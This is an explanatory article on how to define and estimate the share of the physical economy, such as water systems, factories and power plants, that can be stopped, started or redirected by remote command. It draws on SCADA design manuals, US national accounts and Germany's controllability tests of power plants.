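# Measuring how much of the physical economy can be operated remotely

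## What counts as operating equipment remotely?

Remote operation means starting, stopping or adjusting a machine from somewhere else. Water companies, power grids, pipelines and railways depend on it because their pumps, breakers, valves and signals are at scattered sites, and few owners would pay to keep a person at each one. Factories, farms, mines and warehouses use it to varying degrees. The computers and networks that control the machines are called operational technology, to distinguish them from office computers.

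No official statistic measures how much of the physical economy can be operated remotely, meaning the share of manufacturing, energy, transport, agriculture and logistics that someone could stop, start or redirect over a network without a person at the site doing anything. Any estimate depends on what counts as remote operation, and reasonable definitions differ widely. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical equipment. The 1984 entry for *remote control* in its online vocabulary, Electropedia, covers control from any point distant from the switching device. By that definition, a worker in a control room fifty metres from a furnace operates it remotely, though most people would not describe it that way.

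Remote actuation is a narrower term that fits the question better. It means changing what a machine physically does by a command sent over a network, with no one at the site acting on it. Electropedia defines a near equivalent used by engineers, *telecommand* (1984), as the use of telecommunication to change the status of equipment. *Telecontrol equipment*, a short guide from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, adds the most important condition, which is that the controlled site needs no human operator on site.

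### From the screen to the pump

A drinking-water pumping station illustrates how a single remote command works. Seattle Public Utilities has 31 of these stations in its distribution system, and its manual for design engineers, *Chapter 10 I&C (SCADA)* (2021), specifies the signals sent to and from them.

The operator sits in a control centre in front of a SCADA screen. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is software that operators use to monitor and control equipment at many sites. The operator picks a pump and selects "start". Some systems require a second click. DeKalb County's *SCADA Guidelines and Standards* (2021), written for a water department in Georgia, requires the operator to confirm the action. The central computer, or master station, then sends the command to the pumping station over a landline or a radio link.

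The command to start the pump reaches a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators, the parts that act on the physical world, such as valves, motors, breakers and brakes. The PLC passes the command on only if the pump's switch is set to "remote". It then sends a start signal to the motor starter, which feeds current to the motor, and the pump turns.

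Signals also travel back from the equipment to the operator. When a pump's motor starter engages, a contact inside it signals the PLC, which reports the pump as running on the operator's screen. The contact confirms only that the starter has engaged; the flow meter and the pressure gauge on the outlet side show whether water is moving. For its remotely controlled valves, Seattle calls for an explicit check in which the PLC compares the position it ordered with the position reported by the limit switches, and raises an alarm if the two still differ after a set delay. Readings may also reach the operator late because control centres poll their field sites at intervals. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples of polling intervals.

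The chain is nearly the same for a circuit breaker or a railway signal as for a pump, and remote operation requires every part of it. Nobody can remotely start a pump that has a PLC but no line to the control centre, even if it runs automatically all year. The same is true of a pump with a good radio link but a hand-operated starter.

### Levels of remote influence

When people call a plant "connected", they may mean any of several things, from a weak claim to a much stronger one.

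| Level | What someone at a distance can do | Example in a water system |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Look at measurements and alarms | Watch the level in a reservoir |
| Stopping | Halt a machine that is running | Switch off a pump |
| Starting | Set an idle machine going | Switch on a standby pump |
| Changing a setpoint | Move the target value that a controller tries to hold | Raise the sewage level at which a pump cuts in |
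| Redirecting output | Change what a process delivers, or where it goes | Open a valve that feeds another district |
| Reprogramming | Replace the logic that the controller follows | Rewrite the rule for when pumps run |

A level in the table does not always include the levels above it. Stopping is usually easier than starting. DeKalb County's rules separate interlocks, which shut a machine off when something goes wrong, from permissives, which are conditions that must hold before a sequence can begin but which do not halt one already under way. Starting a machine requires satisfying the permissives and then not triggering an interlock, while stopping it requires much less. The shares of activity that someone can remotely stop, start and redirect therefore need separate estimates, and the share that can be stopped will often be the largest. Changing a setpoint counts as redirection if it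 changes the rate or kind of output.

Reprogramming can produce any of the other effects, and the people able to do it are often engineers or a manufacturer with its own access, rather than the operators. It can also be harder to do remotely than its place in the table suggests. Some PLCs have a physical key, and NIST advises owners to leave it in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device. Where owners follow that advice, someone at the site has to turn the key before new logic can be loaded, even though remote stop and start commands still work.

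A connected sensor provides the first level and none of the other five. Electropedia's later entry for *telecontrol* (1988) divides the subject into telemetry, which carries readings, and telecommand, which carries orders. A sensor does only telemetry. It measures a temperature or a pressure and sends the reading, but it isn't connected to a motor. In a typical monitoring system, according to NIST, the readings go to a person, who may then send somebody to check.

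Monitoring equipment remotely is different from controlling it, but many of the available statistics don't separate the two. Counts of the industrial internet of things (industrial machines and sensors connected to networks) put thermometers and valves in the same total. Even at Seattle's well-equipped water utility, which uses SCADA, a system for remote monitoring and control, the extent of remote access varies by equipment. The control centre can monitor the city's emergency wells but not control them. SCADA monitors and controls three of the 65 stations that regulate pressure in the distribution system. The meters on water sold to wholesale customers are called "remotely read", but staff drive out to each of them once a month.

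### Automatic and autonomous equipment

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold. It needs no network or operator, so it is automatic but not remote. Much industrial equipment works the same way. At most of Seattle's wastewater stations, one pump starts when the sewage reaches a set level, a second starts at a higher level, and both stop when the sewage has dropped far enough, all without anyone sending a command. Operators at the centre can change those levels, however, so the stations are also remotely operable. The older air-lift stations start when a probe detects that the tank is full, so they have no level setting to adjust.

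The same actuator can be under either kind of control at different times of day. When a Seattle valve is in manual mode, an operator sends the command to open from a workstation. In automatic mode, the local PLC issues the same command by its own logic. The valve moves the same way in both cases, so an observer standing next to it could not tell which mode it was in. A survey that asks firms only whether they have automated a process would not reveal the difference either.

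The difference between automation and remote operation is clear when a network fails. AutomationDirect (2020), a supplier of control equipment, describes a water utility called Helix whose outlying sites must each be able to run as an "island" if communications fail. Remote operation then ends, but the water keeps flowing. Equipment can therefore be highly automated and still have a remote share of zero, so robot counts, which measure automation, are only weak evidence of remote operation.

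Autonomous equipment does more than a thermostat because it chooses its own movements within a task, with or without a person supervising from a distance. A machine with no driver may therefore have no one controlling it from far away. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery provides for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machines. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European association of farm-machinery makers, lists the supervisor's powers as stopping the machine, restarting it, or bringing it to a safe position. The list does not include steering the machine or changing its task. Even the three listed powers are not remote if the supervisor is standing at the edge of the field.

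A driverless truck might likewise respond only to a remote stop command, in which case it counts only toward the stop share. If it also accepts a new destination, it counts as redirectable too. A crane that a driver controls by joystick from an office in another town is fully remotely operable, even though it has no autonomy.

### What can block a command

The simplest obstacle to remote operation is the switch beside the machine. DeKalb County requires that turning it to "local" block the PLC's commands in both the software and the wiring, so the control centre cannot override it. Some of Seattle's valves have two such switches, one inside the underground vault and one outside it, and both must be set to "remote" before the control centre can operate the valve. A maintenance crew can therefore take a machine out of remote operation for an afternoon, so a sensible estimate has to assume the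 switches are in their normal positions.

Other obstacles block remote operation only under certain conditions. Hard-wired interlocks, such as a trip that cuts the current when a motor overheats, work independently of the PLC and stop the machine whichever mode it is in. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state once it crosses a fixed threshold. Mechanical relief valves do a similar job without electronics. A remote operator can still stop equipment normally, and can start it when conditions are normal, but these protections limit how far the operator can push a process. The limits are less firm in some newer plants because, as NIST notes, certain designs combine control and safety functions that used to be entirely separate.

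Whether equipment can be operated remotely also depends on the network. NIST recommends that owners divide their networks into levels and allow communication only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer in the accounts department has no direct path to a PLC. A stricter version is the one-way link, or data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction. If it points outward from the plant, head office can see every temperature and flow rate but cannot close a valve. In practice, owners do not always keep their networks apart. In *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, Umbelino (2026) counted roughly 180,000 industrial and building-control addresses a month that were reachable from the public internet in 2025.

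### Border cases

A control room inside the plant fence is the hardest case to classify, and probably the one that affects the most output. Refineries, power stations, chemical works and car factories commonly use a distributed control system, which links the controllers across one site to a central supervisory computer. An operator there may run the whole process by sending commands over a network, without touching any equipment. The chain from operator to equipment is technically the same as the pumping station's, but with shorter cables.

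A computer-controlled plant does not count as remote actuation if its operators can give commands only from the site. It does count if they could send the same commands from off site, even if they prefer to work in the building, because the share measures what is possible. The plant's outside connection must therefore carry commands, not only readings. Many plants are connected to the company's wider network, but NIST describes the purpose of that connection as giving the business side a view of production, which is only the first level in the table. A statistic on computer-controlled plants will overstate the remote share, because it includes plants that cannot receive commands from off site.

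A phone call to a worker who then turns a valve does not count either. The IEC made the same distinction in Electropedia's earlier entry for *telecontrol* (1984), which excluded "any use of speech messages". The same applies to an instruction sent through an app, because the worker may still refuse, misunderstand or be absent, and the valve moves only if a person is there to move it. A German test in the energy sector is less strict and accepts some telephone activations. The rule also excludes dispatch software, which can send a thousand delivery vans to new addresses in a minute. This looks a lot like redirecting output, but each van still needs a driver. If the share included this kind of influence over people, it would no longer measure what can happen without them.

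The remaining case is a plant that responds to a price, such as a cold store that cuts its power use whenever electricity becomes expensive. If a manager reads the price and decides, the case is the same as the phone call. If software on the site does it, the answer depends on whether the price is a command, which Electropedia's *command (in telecontrol)* (1984) defines as information used to cause a change of state of equipment. A general market price is not a command, because nobody sets it in order to switch off this particular cold store. The plant is following a rule that the owner wrote and can delete, as a thermostat does. But if the owner has enrolled the cold store in a scheme whose operator sends a signal to reduce its load, and the controller acts on it without anyone on site approving it, that signal is a command and counts, even if it takes the form of a price. Some schemes will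 fall between the two, for instance where the controller may ignore the signal for a fee, so the workable test is whether the sender can rely on the machine to change state.

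## How would the share be calculated?

Once there is a rule for which commands count, the share is a weighted average over sites. For each pumping station, factory or farm, an analyst estimates the fraction of its activity that a remote command could change and multiplies it by the site's weight. The analyst then adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

S = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

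Here f₁ is the fraction for the first site, between 0 and 1, and w₁ is its weight, or how much it counts in the average. The fractions differ for stopping, starting and redirecting, so the analyst calculates the share separately for each. A station with ten equal pumps might have a fraction of 1 for stopping, 0.9 for starting because one pump starts only by hand, and 0.2 for redirecting because only a fifth of its water can go to another district.

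The calculation needs two more conventions. A stop counts even if somebody at the site could undo it ten minutes later, so the share is not an estimate of lost output. A command counts only if it goes to the site's own equipment. Otherwise a remotely operated breaker at a substation would make every factory it supplies remotely stoppable, and the stop share would be close to 100% in any country with a modern grid. Power cuts may do more harm than any command sent to the factory itself, but counting them would measure how much factories depend on electricity.

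### Choosing the weights

The choice of weights can matter more than the facts about the equipment. Suppose an economy has only two sites. A pumping network has 900 controllers, all of which accept remote commands, and its output is worth 10 million a year. A factory has 100 controllers, none of which accept remote commands, and its output is worth 90 million. The remote share is 90% by device and 10% by value. If the network also has more capital than the factory but far fewer staff, two further answers are possible:

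| Weight | Pumping network | Factory | Remote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Capital stock | 150 million | 100 million | 60% |
| Value of output | 10 million | 90 million | 10% |
| Staff, for labour hours | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| Physical throughput | Litres of water | Number of cars | No common unit |

Devices are the easiest thing to count, but a device count gives a controller on a village pump the same weight as one on a blast furnace. It will usually overstate the share, because utilities with scattered sites tend to have many small controllers and to operate them remotely.

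Labour hours have the opposite fault. A site with nobody on it has almost no hours, so the sites run most fully by remote control barely count in the average. Capital stock, the value of buildings and equipment, avoids both problems, but it gives weight to walls and buried pipes that no command can move, and it counts an idle machine as much as a busy one. It also changes slowly because owners keep equipment for a long time.

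Physical throughput, such as megawatt-hours of electricity or tonnes of freight, is the best weight within a sector because it measures what the machines do and doesn't change with prices. Combining sectors requires weighting them by monetary value, because physical units like litres of water and numbers of cars can't be added together.

The usual monetary measure is value added. *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025), a table in the Economic Report of the President, defines it as an industry's gross output minus its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it buys from others and uses up. For example, a car factory's value added includes the value of turning steel into cars but not the value of the steel itself. Value added across all industries and government sums to GDP without counting anything twice.

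The main weakness of a value-weighted share is that it moves with prices. *Value Added by Industry*, on DBnomics, a website that republishes official statistics, shows that value added in American oil and gas extraction rose from $53.8 billion in the second quarter of 2020 to $372.4 billion two years later, both at annual rates. Oil prices had collapsed in 2020 and then recovered. The weight of an average oil field would have grown about sevenfold even if nobody had installed any new equipment. A change in the share from one year to the next may therefore have nothing to do with remote operation.

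A reasonable compromise is to use throughput within each sector, where someone has measured it, and value added to combine the sectors. Even then, a single connection can affect the shares very differently. Suppose the factory in the example connects one of its 100 controllers to an outside network, and that controller runs a step the whole production line needs. The share of remote devices rises from 90% to 90.1%. The stop share by value rises from 10% to 100%, while the start share stays at 10%.

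### Why stopping and starting differ

Many processes consist of steps in series, all of which have to work for the process to produce anything. Suppose a process has ten such steps, and each is remotely operable with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Starting the process remotely requires all ten to be remotely operable, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Stopping it remotely requires only one, and the probability that none of the ten can be operated remotely is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so someone can almost always stop the process.

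Equipment that is 80% remote thus gives a start share of 11% and a stop share of almost 100%. The gap is wider for longer processes, with the start share falling to about 1% at twenty steps. Each step would need a probability of about 0.93 to give an even chance of starting all ten.

However, independence is a poor assumption. The steps in one plant usually share an outside connection and a security policy, and often a supplier of control equipment, so if one step accepts commands from off site, the others are more likely to as well. The results depend on how the remotely operable steps are spread across plants. In every row below, 80% of all steps are remotely operable.

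| How the remote steps are spread | Plants where a remote operator can start all ten steps | Plants where a remote operator can stop at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11% | Almost 100% |
| Eight remote and two manual steps in every plant | 0% | 100% |
| No incoming link at one plant in ten, independent steps at the rest | 28% | 90% |
| All ten steps or none | 80% | 80% |

The third row assumes that each step in a plant with an incoming link is operable with probability 8/9, which keeps the overall average at 0.8. The second row may be closest to factories where machines do most of the work but people still load materials and clear jams. If so, remote coverage could be high while the start share is near zero.

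In the table, the start share never exceeds 80% and the stop share never falls below it, however the steps are spread. To start the process, an operator needs the first step, which is remote at only 80% of plants. At those plants, the operator can also stop the process. Equipment coverage is therefore a ceiling for the start share and a floor for the stop share. If coverage differs between steps, the least-covered step sets the ceiling and the best-covered one sets the floor. A survey that reports only how many machines are remotely operable at each step is still enough to put limits on both shares.

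All this applies to steps in series. Ten identical pumps side by side behave differently, because stopping one removes only a tenth of the flow. If each has a probability of 0.8, the expected share is 80% for both stopping and starting, so there is no gap. For steps in series, the 11% assumes a cold start, and the gap is smaller after a brief stop. If a remote operator halted one step and the other nine are still warm and loaded, restarting may take a single command.

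Redirecting a process that is already running requires control over only the steps whose settings have to change. If three of the ten steps have to change, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of accepting a new setpoint, an operator can redirect the process remotely about 51% of the time. The redirect share could therefore be larger than the start share. It could also be much smaller, because some machines that accept a stop command don't accept a new setpoint, and a plant built for one product may not be able to make anything else.

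### Weights from the national accounts

The American national accounts provide value added for each sector the share covers. The Economic Report of the President puts manufacturing at 10.0% of GDP in the second quarter of 2024 and agriculture, forestry and fishing at 0.8%. FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), from the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts mining at 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026, and FRED puts utilities at 1.5% in every quarter of 2025. Transport and warehousing produced $1,054.6 billion at an annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to ALFRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), from the bank's archive of data releases. That is 3.3% of the $31,865.7 billion of GDP in ALFRED's *Value Added by Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Mining, utilities and transport had the same percentages in mid-2024, so mixing the dates makes little difference.

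| Sector | Share of US GDP | Weight in the combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, including oil refining | 10.0% | 59% |
| Transport and warehousing, including pipelines | 3.3% | 19% |
| Energy (utilities, plus oil and gas extraction) | 2.4% | 14% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 0.8% | 5% |
| Mining other than oil and gas | 0.5% | 3% |
| Total | 17.0% | 100% |

Oil and gas are the most likely source of double counting. DBnomics' *Components of Value Added by Industry* includes oil and gas extraction in mining, so adding a separate "oil and gas" figure to the mining total counts extraction twice. To avoid this, the table counts extraction under energy instead of mining. According to DBnomics, oil and gas made up 63% of mining in the last quarter of 2023. Applying that proportion to mining's current 1.4% of GDP gives 0.9% for oil and gas and 0.5% for the rest. Much of the rest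 is support services, some of them for oil wells. *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024) lists mines themselves at only 0.3% of GDP for 2023.

The same barrel of oil then passes through two more sectors. Refineries belong to manufacturing, under "petroleum and coal products". Pipelines belong to transport, as the notes to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *For-Hire Transportation Industry's Contribution to Gross Domestic Product (GDP) by Mode* show. The oil isn't counted twice, because each sector is credited only with the value it adds. But a discussion of control rooms may need to group evidence about pipelines with energy, even though their weight in the calculation stays with transport.

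The table understates two sectors. The Economic Report's figure for utilities covers only private companies, so a city-owned utility such as Seattle's falls under government. The transport figure covers only firms that carry goods or passengers for a fee, so a supermarket's own trucks fall under retail. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Satellite Accounts* (2025) list this in-house transport separately. It contributed 1.4% of GDP in 2024, according to the bureau's release as published by Air Freight News. Adding all of it to the transport row would double-count the trucks that manufacturers and farmers run for themselves, which are already included in the manufacturing and farming rows.

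The total leaves out much other physical work. Construction is 4.5% of GDP, more than transport. Education, health care and social assistance together are 8.7%, and repair shops are part of the 2.2% for "other services". People do most of this work by hand or with handheld tools, so including it would probably lower the share. A hypothetical combined share of 30% would fall to 24% if construction were added with a remote share of zero, and to 17% if education, health care and social assistance were also added at zero. Two estimates of the remote share are therefore comparable only if they cover the same sectors.

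Manufacturing affects the result most. If all of the country's power stations, utility networks and oil wells could be operated remotely, but nothing else could, the combined share would be 14%. If the share of manufacturing that can be operated remotely were unknown, the combined share would have a range 59 percentage points wide, even with perfect information about everything else. Manufacturing matters even more in the European Union, where it was 14.02% of GDP in 2024, according to World Bank data in Trading Economics' *European Union* (2026).

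### Estimates of remote work

The nearest published figures are estimates of how much work people can do from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely at home. These jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of wages, so the choice of weights matters here too. They classified occupations using survey answers from O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They ruled out an occupation if, for instance, most of its workers were outdoors every day or its average worker used email less than once a month.

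Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, used the language model GPT-4o to label each individual task in O*NET. Under these labels, 34% of tasks were remote, meaning that a person could do them entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. The analyst checked only a small random sample of the labels by hand and found that they seemed accurate. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled as remote, and 18% had all of their top three.

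Epoch AI attributes the gap between its results and Dingel and Neiman's partly to the studies' different purposes. Dingel and Neiman were writing about the pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person, whereas Epoch AI wanted to predict which tasks AI agents with control of a computer might soon take over.

Neither figure measures machines that accept commands. This kind of estimate counts a payroll clerk at a car factory as remote, although the clerk operates no machinery and the presses may have no outside connection. An unstaffed pumping station barely registers because it involves almost no tasks, although its pumps are fully remote. A control-room operator who sends commands to distant valves all day may count as non-remote if the employer allows the work only from the control room. The estimates can be too high or too low, so 34% is neither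 an upper nor a lower limit on the share of the physical economy that can be operated remotely.

Remote tasks are clustered in certain occupations in Epoch AI's results. If each task had an independent 0.34 probability of being remote, fewer than 1% of occupations would have five remote tasks out of five. The actual figure is 13%, so some occupations are almost entirely remote and many others are hardly remote at all. The steps of industrial processes may cluster in the same way, but data on occupations can't show whether they do.

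### Ranking the evidence

Direct evidence about machines varies a great deal in quality. The best evidence shows a machine responding to a command, and the weakest shows only that someone described it as connected. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

1. Live tests. Someone off site sends a real command, and a meter shows whether the machine responded. Germany's test in the energy sector is the main example.
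2. Operating records. Logs of routine remote commands prove that the equipment responds, but they miss machines that could accept commands and never receive any.
3. Site documents. Engineering manuals like Seattle's list which stations accept which commands. They describe the design, and equipment may since have failed or changed.
4. Legal requirements. A rule that certain equipment must accept remote commands covers a whole class of sites at once, but owners don't always comply.
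5. Official surveys of firms. These have good samples, but they tend to ask which technologies a firm uses, not whether its machines accept outside commands.
6. Proxy measures. Robot counts measure automation. Counts of internet-exposed devices, such as Umbelino's, have no total to divide by, though Umbelino's firm, Bitsight, has looked for one.
7. Vendor surveys. The respondents are often customers or likely customers, the questions may treat monitoring and control as the same thing, and the company publishing the results sells the equipment.

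The kinds of evidence are ordered by how well they show that a given machine responds, and the stronger kinds often cover fewer machines. A live test at fifty plants is conclusive for those fifty, but it supports an estimate for five thousand only if the fifty are a representative sample. A legal requirement is weaker evidence about any one plant but may be more informative about the sector.

This difference is a reason to give ranges. The low end should count only activity that tests, records or site documents show can be operated remotely, and the high end should also count activity whose status is unknown. If tests showed that 40% of a sector's output could be operated remotely, and site documents showed that another 25% was operated by hand, the range would be 40% to 75%. Where there is almost no evidence either way, the range would run from near zero to near 100%, and it is more honest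 to report the share as "not known".

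## How much of the energy system can be operated remotely?

The best direct evidence on remote operation in any sector comes from Germany, where once a year grid operators must order power plants to cut their output and check whether it falls. In 2025, the first year of the test, 73% of the tested solar capacity and 86% of the tested wind capacity responded. For grids, meters, pipelines and oil platforms, the evidence is mostly rules, equipment counts and individual sites, which are a much weaker guide to how many machines would respond.

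### How Germany tests its plants

On sunny, windy days, German power plants can produce more electricity than customers use or the lines can carry, and grid operators then have to turn some plants down. An amendment to the Energy Industry Act in February 2025 introduced an annual check (*Steuerbarkeitscheck*) of whether the operators can do this. *Guidelines Contrabillity Check in accordance with § 12 para. 2 d EnWG*, from the four companies that run Germany's high-voltage transmission grid, summarises the duty. Grid operators at every level test the generation and storage plants on their own networks and send the results to the operator above them, which checks that they are plausible. The four transmission operators must then send a national report to the regulator and the energy ministry by 30 November.

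The grid operator picks a time when the plant is feeding power into the grid, sends a command to reduce output, and checks whether the measured output drops. Timing matters because a solar plant would show no drop at night even if its controls worked. A 2026 white paper published by PPC, a German maker of smart-meter equipment, assumes that a test may cut a plant's output for up to an hour. enercity Netz (2025), the grid company in Hanover, told owners that it would run its tests during September but could not name the day, which gave them little chance to prepare.

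A remote command can be very basic. Westfalen Weser Netz, a distribution company, explains in its *FAQ* that it orders plants to cut generation to zero by sending a pulse through the power lines, which a receiver at each plant picks up. The receiver sends nothing back, unlike the Seattle pump with its "running" signal, so the company has to infer the response from its measurements. It also can't turn down a single plant to check a repair, so an owner who replaces a faulty receiver has to wait for the next annual check to find out whether the new one works.

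The 2025 check left out plants under 100 kW, which excluded almost all rooftop solar on houses. From 2026 the duty extends to smaller plants, but PPC notes that it applies only to those that are technically controllable. A plant with no control equipment is therefore not tested, rather than counted as a failure. The law provides no physical test for equipment that consumes electricity, so heat pumps and car chargers are also left out, although grid operators can throttle some of them.

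According to PPC, a telephone call can also count as an activation under certain conditions. A call to a control centre that then sends a command to an unstaffed wind farm fits the definition of remote actuation, but a call to a worker inside a power station does not. The national results don't separate these two kinds of call. Calls to workers are most likely to matter for large conventional power stations, which have staff to answer them.

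### What the 2025 test found

TransnetBW's *Strom im Überfluss* (2026), a briefing from one of the four transmission operators, gives the share that responded, by technology and size:

| Plant size | Solar | Wind | Biomass | Other | Storage | Conventional | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW to 1 MW | 60% | 73% | 50% | 45% | 20% | 35% | 57% |
| 1 to 10 MW | 82% | 86% | 47% | 54% | 27% | 37% | 82% |
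| Over 10 MW | 79% | 100% | 30% | 48% | 77% | 81% | 78% |
| All tested sizes | 73% | 86% | 47% | 50% | 74% | 77% | |

The totals make sense only as averages weighted by capacity, although the briefing describes the failures as a share of "cases", which could mean a share of plants. Storage shows this most clearly. Even if all the storage plants under 10 MW had responded at the higher rate of 27%, a total of 74% would require 77x + 27(1 − x) = 74, where x is the weight of the plants over 10 MW. This gives x = 0.94. Plants over 10 MW can't plausibly be 94% of all storage plants by number, because small ones are far more common, but they could well have 94% of the capacity. The same calculation for conventional plants gives the largest class a weight of at least 91%. The solar total also fits weighting by capacity. Commercial roofs far outnumber large solar parks, so a simple count of plants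 would put that total close to 60%.

So 73% means that the plants that responded make up 73% of the tested solar capacity. Within one technology, capacity is a reasonable guide to how much electricity a plant produces.

Small plants did worse overall, but size doesn't explain everything. Biomass plants over 10 MW had a response rate of only 30%, lower than that of small biomass plants. Only 20% to 27% of the capacity in storage plants under 10 MW responded, even though most new storage of that size consists of batteries, which are electronic, have few moving parts and should be among the easiest machines in the energy system to control remotely. Owners probably operate many of these batteries remotely through their own links but lack a working link to the grid operator.

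Westfalen Weser Netz says failures can occur because a receiver has no power supply, is wired wrongly to the plant or is defective. It also does not rule out errors in its own analysis caused by unclear data. A plant that reduces its output only partly probably has a defect as well. The owner pays for the repair and, if they miss the deadline, faces a penalty of €10 per kilowatt per month, or €5,000 a month for a 500 kW plant.

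The test has errors in both directions as a measure of what anyone could stop remotely. Telephone activations may make the figure for conventional plants too high. The figures for solar, wind and storage are more likely to be too low, because a plant that doesn't respond to the grid operator may still respond to commands from someone else. In Germany, specialised trading firms sell the output of many renewable plants, and the four transmission operators observe that more and more of these firms reduce the plants' output when prices are negative (Übertragungsnetzbetreiber, 2026). Inverter makers may also have their own access.

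In the test, about a quarter of the plants that the law requires to be remotely controllable were not, according to TransnetBW. Where a similar law is the only evidence that other equipment can be controlled remotely, a reasonable first guess is that about a quarter of it can't be, though the share could be far larger if nobody has ever tested the equipment. The German figure may improve once owners have paid some penalties. The 2026 check was the first to include smaller plants, and its report was due on 30 November 2026.

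### From tested plants to the whole solar fleet

A result for plants over 100 kW says little about millions of small roofs. Agora Energiewende's *Installierte PV-Leistung in Deutschland 2025 nach Anlagensegment* (2026), a chart from a Berlin think tank, divides Germany's 118 GW of solar capacity into four groups:

| Type of solar plant | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Ground-mounted | 40 GW |
| On buildings, over 25 kW | 39 GW |
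| On buildings, up to 25 kW | 38 GW |
| Plug-in panels | 1 GW |

The tested capacity has to be estimated, because the chart divides plants on buildings at 25 kW and the test starts at 100 kW. The response rates of 60%, 82% and 79% average 73% only if plants over 1 MW make up between 59% and 68% of the tested solar capacity. If those plants are roughly the 40 GW of ground-mounted ones, the test covered between 58 and 68 GW. This is approximate, because some rooftop plants exceed 1 MW and some ground-mounted plants are smaller.

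At a response rate of 73%, between 43 and 49 GW would have turned down on command. That is 36% to 42% of the whole fleet, if no smaller plant responds. The main uncertainty is how many plants between 25 and 100 kW accept commands. If all of them did, the share would rise to between 51% and 54%, so the full range is 36% to 54%.

The lower part of that range is more likely. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), the German parliament's research service, reported that many grid operators have no way to reduce the output of plants between 25 and 100 kW, even when the plants have the necessary equipment. The law generally doesn't require plants under 25 kW to be controllable, and very few are. The research service also cited estimates that only about half of German solar plants are controllable. That figure is plausible as a share of capacity, but it can't be a count of plants because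 so many of them are small.

These figures cover only what grid operators can do. If inverter makers can send commands to small rooftop solar systems, the share of the fleet that someone could stop remotely may be much higher than 54%.

The German government expects grid operators to be able to control many more small plants remotely. *Stromversorgung in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2025), its answer to questions from members of parliament, cites a law that requires solar plants over 7 kW to get a smart meter and a control device. The law's target is to equip 90% of the relevant metering points by the end of 2032. In July 2026 comments on a draft law, however, the transmission operators expected few owners of plants under 25 kW to provide reliable control, even under threat of penalties. Owners have been installing several hundred thousand plants of 2 to 10 kW every year.

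Testing so many plants by turning them down would also waste electricity. PPC calculates that turning down 98.3 GW of solar for an hour in ideal conditions would waste up to 98.3 GWh. It proposes a digital check in which a central computer checks whether each plant's control equipment is connected and which commands it supports. This would be cheap and would catch broken connections, but it would show only that messages get through, not that the plant's output falls. PPC also sells equipment that such a check would use.

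### Turning plants down in practice

German grid operators don't only send these commands in tests. When a line is about to overload, they order plants on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more, which engineers call redispatch. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German energy regulator, recorded 15,549 GWh of reductions in 2025, of which 9,379 GWh came from renewable plants:

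| Plants turned down | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore wind | 3,351 GWh | Down about 27% |
| Onshore wind | 3,225 GWh | Down about 5% |
| Solar | 2,704 GWh | Up about 94% |

Local grid companies do much of this. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Redispatching with renewables in the second quarter of 2025* (2025) reports that problems in distribution networks caused 49% of that quarter's renewable reductions.

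These records are good evidence that remote curtailment works at scale, but they would give a very poor estimate of the share of the energy system that can be operated remotely. Less than 4% of renewable electricity was curtailed in 2025, because grid operators turn down only as much as the lines require. The records also include 6,170 GWh of reductions at non-renewable plants, many of which are staffed power stations where a worker may have carried out the order.

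Prices can trigger the same commands. According to TransnetBW, transmission operators sell the output of many subsidised plants, and since 2025 they have had to turn down the controllable ones in steps when the day-ahead price falls below −€100 per MWh. These plants respond to a grid operator's command, unlike a cold store that follows the market by itself.

None of this shows that anyone can remotely start a plant. The German check only tests reductions in output. Solar and wind plants usually resume when the grid operator lifts the limit, as long as there is sun or wind, but restarting after a brief stop is very different from starting a coal plant that has been cold for a week. The evidence on redirecting also covers only reductions. Many German receivers accept only a few fixed steps, typically 60%, 30% and 0% of rated output, which let the grid operator choose a lower rate but not raise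 output above what the weather allows.

### Grids, meters and household equipment

Transmission grids are probably the most remotely operable part of the energy system. Most of their substations have no permanent staff, and operators in a control centre can usually open and close the breakers to isolate a faulty line or reroute power without sending anyone. Distribution networks have far more switches, many of them manual, and after a fault a crew often has to drive out to reconnect the last few streets. The share of distribution switches that accept remote commands is not known.

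Grid operators also change the output of power stations automatically. Supply and demand must match from second to second, or the grid's frequency drifts. A computer at the control centre measures the imbalance, divides the correction among the participating power stations and sends each one a new setpoint every few seconds. The station's own controller then adjusts the flow of steam, gas or water to the turbine. Engineers call this automatic generation control, and it is a clear case of redirection, since nobody at the station does anything. But it can't start a cold station, and it can adjust running machines only within the range their owners have made available.

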